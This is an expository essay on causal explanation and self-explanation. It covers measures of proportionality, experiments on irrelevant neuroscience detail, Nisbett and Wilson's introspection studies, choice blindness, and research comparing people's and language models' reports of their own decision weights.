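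Strevens's procedure also removes irrelevant additions, which the probabilistic measures of explanatory power handled badly. It reduces "She heard the forecast and knows about Washington" to "She heard the forecast", because the forecast is just as sufficient for her taking an umbrella without the second part. Rubenstein shows that some definitions of proportionality fail to exclude such additions. One example is the claim that Sophie pecked because the patch was red and black holes exist. Black holes exist in every situation worth considering, so this combination is present exactly when the patch is red and varies with her pecking just as closely. Those definitions therefore let the mention of black holes stay, while Strevens's procedure removes it.

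It is hard to know when to stop removing detail. Laura Franklin-Hall points out that Sophie would also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. "Someone showed her a red patch, or fed her, or tickled her chin, or stimulated her cerebellum" is less specific than "someone showed her a red patch" and covers more of the situations in which she pecks. Proportionality therefore seems to favour this absurd explanation over the ordinary one it was meant to defend. The same problem arises without the word "or". Any poison would have killed Socrates, but "he drank some poison" is hardly a better explanation of his death than "he drank hemlock".

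Woodward replies that scientists have good reasons not to lump such factors together. A variable should be something that a single intervention can change. Factors belong in separate variables if they work through different pathways and can be changed independently. Feeding Sophie and showing her a patch meet both conditions. The reply is sensible, but it means that the result of applying proportionality depends heavily on an earlier decision about what counts as one factor. Rubenstein notes that it also requires a precise way to tell one intervention from another and one pathway from another.

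Strevens instead requires the remaining description to be cohesive: roughly, it must cover one kind of causal process. If "one kind" means physically similar, this requirement threatens explanations that cite desires, because the processes behind wanting a drink may be physically quite varied. Brian Weatherson suggests judging cohesion from the standpoint of the science that gives the explanation. Psychology could then treat "she wanted a drink" as a single kind of cause.

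### Putting a number on proportionality

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, distinguish proportionality from specificity, which is how much control a cause gives over its effect. Both measures start from I, the average number of bits by which setting the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect:

specificity = I / (uncertainty about the effect)

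proportionality = I / (joint uncertainty about the cause and the effect)

Each runs from 0 to 1. The table applies them to Sophie and her 32 shades.

| How someone describes the cause | Specificity | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patch is red | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether the patch is scarlet | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Which of the 32 shades it is | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Describing the patch only as scarlet or not scarlet scores badly on both measures, because it leaves open whether Sophie will peck at a patch that isn't scarlet. Giving the exact shade scores badly only on proportionality. Anyone who can set the shade completely controls whether she pecks, but most of that detail is superfluous.

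Gebharter and Eronen prove that a mental state can be more proportional to its effects than the brain state that realises it, but never more specific. The brain state fixes the mental state, so the mental state carries no information about the effect that the brain state lacks. They follow the view that an explanation is better the more it reveals about what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, specificity determines how good an explanation is, so "she wanted a drink" can at best equal a neural explanation. The two are equal only if neural differences have no further effect given what she wanted. They doubt that this condition is often met. It fails, for example, if one mental state leads to another with probability 0.70 when one brain state realises it and 0.69 when another does.

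Gebharter and Eronen acknowledge that this result ignores the effort of giving and understanding an explanation. In The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo argue that people sensibly leave out even some details that make a difference. One brand of cigarettes may be slightly more carcinogenic than the rest, but someone who wants to avoid lung cancer should not smoke any of them, so "smoking causes lung cancer" is all she needs to know. By the same reasoning, hardly anyone would want a map of Ruth's neurons to improve a prediction from 0.69 to 0.70. Woodward replied that he had mainly been thinking of cases where leaving out detail loses almost nothing, such as describing a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of the motions of all its molecules. If Kinney and Lombrozo are right, how much detail to include depends partly on what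 the listener has to decide.

### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

Woodward wrote in 2021 that he knew of no experiment asking people to judge "red" against "scarlet". But psychologists have studied whether people notice useless detail about the brain in an explanation. Deena Weisberg and colleagues published the best-known experiments in 2008. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues describe the design and repeat it in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024).

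Participants read about 18 psychological findings. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation said that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. A bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added a detail that explained nothing further, that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was on a scale from −3 to 3.

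The 81 novices rated bad explanations −0.73 on average without the neuroscience and 0.16 with it. Their ratings of good explanations barely changed (0.86 without it and 0.90 with it). The 22 students on a neuroscience course also rated bad explanations higher when they contained the neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it.

Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, identified weaknesses in this design. The versions with neuroscience were longer, and the extra words interrupted the bad explanations, which could have hidden their circularity. In four new experiments with 385 students, the researchers put the irrelevant sentence at the end and compared it with other kinds of filler. The table shows results from three of the experiments,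 in points on a seven-point scale.

| Students | Comparison | Gain from neuroscience | Gain from a good explanation instead of a circular one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | No extra sentence | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 90 | No extra sentence | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 90 (same students) | Irrelevant social science | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 96 | Irrelevant natural science or mathematics | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 96 (same students) | Irrelevant social science | 0.53 | 0.79 |

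In the first experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised ratings more than replacing a circular explanation with a good one. The effect of the added sentence was about as large for good explanations as for circular ones, unlike in the original study. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that people judged longer explanations more satisfying, but length cannot be the whole reason, since neuroscience also raised ratings more than other irrelevant material. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that people regard the brain as the best explanation of anything mental. The students also admired neuroscience more than the other sciences, so prestige may have contributed, but natural science raised ratings only slightly more than social science.

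Pictures of brains seem to add little. They raised ratings by only 0.05 points beyond the effect of the sentence about neuroscience. Michael et al. (2013) combined their own ten experiments with data from an earlier study and found that a brain image had little or no influence on whether people agreed with an article.

The replications by Väth and colleagues had mixed results. Over many years, 887 German biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 alone and 0.28 with neuroscience, while the bad one scored close to zero either way, so the irrelevant detail didn't help the bad explanation and apparently hurt the good one. An online study used all 18 findings and 430 people, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience. Neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect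 shrank as expertise grew. Ratings varied about as much from one finding to another as between good and bad explanations, which is a reason not to rely on the single finding that the students rated.

Overall, the evidence suggests a real but modest effect. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, cited by Väth and colleagues, found a mild influence on laypeople. The effect was stronger when researchers asked how satisfying an explanation was than when they asked how convincing it was or had people reach a jury verdict.

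### Preferences as evidence

These experiments make it risky to assume that the explanations people like are good ones. Restating a finding doesn't explain it, however satisfying people find the restatement. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other doubtful preferences, including those for explanations that add an empty label and for explanations with more causes. The preference for more causes is in some tension with the weak preference for simplicity in the seating experiments. According to Kinney and Lombrozo, Woodward thinks that people's actual causal reasoning is a good guide to how they ought to reason, because evolution and learning have tuned it to their goals. The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience is a clear exception.

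However, the participants may have valued the irrelevant detail only because they thought it was relevant. People usually mention things for a reason, so a listener who knows little about the brain could reasonably assume that the frontal lobes mattered. This would explain why experts are less susceptible, and it would mean that the participants cared about relevance but misjudged it. On average, people in these studies also preferred real explanations to circular ones. Their preferences are therefore some evidence of what makes an explanation good, and better evidence when they know enough about the subject to recognise an irrelevant detail.

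Participants in the treasure game could see the whole maze and the rules were simple, so they were well placed to judge which beliefs mattered. But their rankings show which beliefs people choose to attribute, not which attributions are best. Researchers could test which are best by giving listeners different statements about the player, changing the maze, and seeing which statements lead to the most accurate predictions of where she goes next.

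## Do people cite what moved them when they explain themselves?

People seem better placed to explain their own behaviour than other people's. Ruth doesn't have to work out from her behaviour that she hopes to be in her aunt's will. But she may know all her motives without knowing which of them led her to act. If she says she visited to cheer her aunt up, her answer can be sincere, accurate about her state of mind and informative, even if she went because she hoped to be in the will.

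This makes self-explanation a demanding test of whether people cite what is causally relevant. It is hard to study because researchers need to know the real cause without relying on the participant's account, so they have usually arranged the cause themselves.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked. Position also affected the choices of 378 shoppers who compared four different nightgowns.

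Since the stockings were identical, only position could favour one pair over another. A shopper who said she chose her pair because it was sheerer was wrong about the stockings, but she may have reported her reason correctly if she believed the pair was sheerer and chose it for that. Position may have caused that belief, in which case position would be part of what Malle calls the causal history of her reason. The shoppers were wrong, as a group, to deny that position mattered, but the study doesn't show that the beliefs they cited were causally irrelevant.

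In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to say "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, students who had learned the relevant pair gave the target word 20 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for those who had not. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, although nearly all of them could remember nearly all the pairs. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. These statements were probably accurate, and familiarity may have helped bring the word to mind, but they left out the word pairs, without which some students would have answered differently.

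Nisbett and Wilson also showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold and rigid in the other, but his accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version found these features attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version denied that disliking him had affected their view of his accent, and said that his accent had made them like him less. They were presumably accurate about disliking the accent but wrong to deny that his manner had influenced their view of it. The study doesn't rule out that the accent also lowered their opinion of him.

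### Theories about why anyone would do it

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, not by remembering the mental process. These judgements draw on general theories that people mostly share with others in their culture. For example, sheerness, unlike position on a table, is a plausible reason for liking stockings. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't there.

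On this view, people will often be right about themselves, because the real cause is often noticeable and plausible. But observers who share the same theories should do equally well. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job application and rate the applicant. They varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and measured each fact's effect by comparing ratings with and without it. The women said how each fact had influenced their ratings, and observers who had not read the application predicted each fact's influence from a brief description.

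| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of women's reports with real effects | Correlation of women's reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women correctly identified which facts were causally relevant to their judgements of intelligence, but not to their other judgements. Observers were about as accurate as the women for every judgement. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report shows awareness of an influence only if it is more accurate than an observer's prediction. These results support their theory, though each correlation is based on only five pairs of averages.

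### Objections to the early studies

An average effect across a group doesn't show what moved any one person. Of every 100 students who had learned the relevant word pair, about 20 gave the target word, but about 10 would have given it anyway, assuming learning the pair stopped nobody from giving it. The pair therefore made the difference for only about half of those who gave the word, and nobody knows which half. A student who said he answered "Tide" because his mother used it may have been right. Similarly, each woman in the job study read only one version of the application, so a woman could have been right about her own reaction to the spilled coffee even if most people reacted differently.

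This objection is weaker when nearly everyone reports the same influence. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Including a description of the baby's messy crib changed the average emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but 86 percent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. They could all be right only if the description had greatly reduced the impact for some of the remaining 14 percent.

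Shoppers may also have answered a different question from the one the researchers meant. The interviewers first asked which stockings were the best quality, so "why?" could have sounded like a request for evidence of quality, which a stocking's position doesn't provide. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tested whether people know the psychological causes of a decision, rather than whether they can introspect on the process of deciding. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't explain why shoppers denied the influence of position when the interviewers asked about it directly.

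Nisbett and Wilson accept that some shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, criticise the studies more broadly for failing to deal with demand characteristics, the cues that lead participants to respond as they think the experimenter expects. They also consider the comparison with observers confounded, because observers might pick up the same expectations. The observers' agreement with participants would then not show that both groups relied on theories about causes.

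Finally, the results may depend on whether people pay attention to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson say their studies don't show what people could report if an experimenter alerted them in advance or trained them to introspect. Even a direct question made a difference in the word-pair study, where about a third of students then said the pairs had probably influenced them. But a question can also suggest an influence that wasn't there. For one target word, the number of students who reported an influence was 2.44 times the number the pair had probably influenced.

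### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no experimental programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, and offered "choice blindness" experiments as a remedy. In these, people choose between two options, the experimenter secretly gives them the one they rejected, and they then have to explain their choice.

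Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported the original experiment in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. According to a summary by the medical publisher NEJM, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. They explained six of their choices while looking at the photograph again, but in three of these cases the experimenters had swapped it for the one they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 13 percent of the swaps. In most of the other swaps, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down.

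The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then swapped the contents of the containers before the shoppers tried their choice again. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

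The experimenters in these studies know which option each person chose, so they can rule out some explanations without relying on group averages. Suppose a man chooses a dark-haired woman, receives the photograph of a fair-haired one, and says he chose her for her fair hair. His explanation is inaccurate, because he didn't choose her, and causally irrelevant, because her hair can't have led him to choose the other woman. If he says he likes a kind smile, he may be describing a real preference that also guided his original choice. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) tested the effect with financial products. Of the explanations from people who missed the swap, 62 percent kept to their initial preferences, while 20 percent implied a significant change.

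The experiments don't reveal what led to the original choice, so they can't show whether people explain their real choices correctly. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that earlier comparisons found no significant difference between explanations of real and swapped choices in features such as certainty, detail and emotion. True and invented explanations can sound alike, so this similarity doesn't prove that people make up their reasons in both cases.

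### Noticing the swap and saying nothing

Some people who seem blind to a swap may have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran the task on a computer, with eight swaps per person. They then told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the pairs involved.

| Result | Colour photographs (41 people) | Faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
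| Swaps that people reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that they identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Pairs without a swap that they wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |

In the experiment with colour photographs, ten people never reported a swap but later said they had noticed. Nine of them thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. These people knew they had chosen the other picture and went along with the task, so they were not mistaken about their motives.

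Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps, whether or not they reported the swaps. Grassi and colleagues take this as evidence that people had noticed them. But in the experiment with faces, pupils widened even after swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. Those participants may have noticed the swap and forgotten it, or their pupils may have responded to a swap they were not aware of. The evidence that people noticed swaps without reporting them is therefore stronger for the colour photographs than for the faces.

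It is unclear how far this applies to the original experiment, which used sleight of hand. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had confirmed that participants weren't simply afraid to speak up. But in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents detected about 10 percent of swaps at the time and more than half when questioned afterwards. Detection also depends on how similar the options are. In *Haptic choice blindness* (2013), people who chose between objects by touch noticed about 22 percent of swaps between similar objects and 70 percent between more distinctive ones.

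People may also explain a choice wrongly because they have forgotten what they chose. *'I would not have done that'* (Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 500 people, in which participants selectively forgot unsuccessful guesses within minutes. They reconstructed past decisions partly from what they thought they would have decided and what they would decide now. Someone could therefore defend the wrong jam because she misremembers her choice, even if she knew her reasons when she made it.

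### Comparing reported weights with actual choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, avoided the problem of group averages by estimating what influenced each person separately. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. The options differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers fitted models to each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person had given each attribute. Participants then reported the weights they thought they had used.

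They also reported their method, such as weighing several attributes or going by just one. In two more studies, observers saw all of another participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy.

| Choices | Average correlation of own reports with estimated weights | Same for observers | People who reported their method correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
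| Homes, same set for everyone | 0.80 | 0.63 | 35% |
| Homes, new set for each person | 0.86 | not tested | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 | 47% |

People thus knew a good deal about which attributes were causally relevant to their choices. They knew less about their method, which they would have reported correctly 17 percent of the time by guessing. About half of those choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the average correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, who guessed only 0.44 on average.

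Participants did better than observers, so they passed Nisbett and Wilson's own test for awareness. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likely reason, but accept that participants may have used other knowledge about themselves, such as that they hate small homes. The source of their knowledge doesn't matter to the question of whether people cite what moved them.

Earlier studies of this kind had found much less self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues think this is partly because research from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone fully weighs every attribute. Only 40 percent of participants in their own studies did so. The conditions in these studies were also favourable to self-knowledge, because a table set out the attributes and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they chose. Morris and colleagues did not test whether guiding people's attention improves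 their accuracy, but they suggest doing so.

The results are compatible with the stocking study. People may know how much they care about size and kitchens without knowing that an option's position affected them, since they didn't mean to consider position. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested influences of this sort in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*. They gave 727 people tasks designed to induce 11 well-known biases, including the anchoring effect, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Participants' reports of how far each bias had affected them correlated at between 0.3 and 0.45 with its actual effect. These correlations are clearly better than chance but well below the figures for homes, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

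Researchers have also given this kind of task to language models. *Worth the Weight* compared them with 436 people who chose between homes and reported how much weight they gave each feature, and concluded that the models knew their own weightings accurately. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), the experimenters set the real cause themselves by training two OpenAI models, since superseded, to choose according to randomly generated weights. The models' reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they had learned, according to a post about the paper. The models could not have guessed random weights from how people usually choose, and they could not have inferred them from their own earlier choices, because they gave their reports in a new conversation. No experiment on people has ruled out both of these explanations so cleanly.

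Even someone who knows her weights perfectly can give the wrong explanation of a single choice. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.6, the kitchen 0.3 and quiet 0.1. Home A is slightly bigger than home B (by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) and has a much better kitchen (by 0.8), but home B is far quieter (by 1.0). Home A's advantage is

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.20

so she chooses it. Had the homes been the same size, A would still have won by 0.14. Had their kitchens been equally good, B would have won by 0.04. If she says that she chose A because it was bigger, she is right that it was bigger and that size matters most to her, but it was the kitchen that made the difference.
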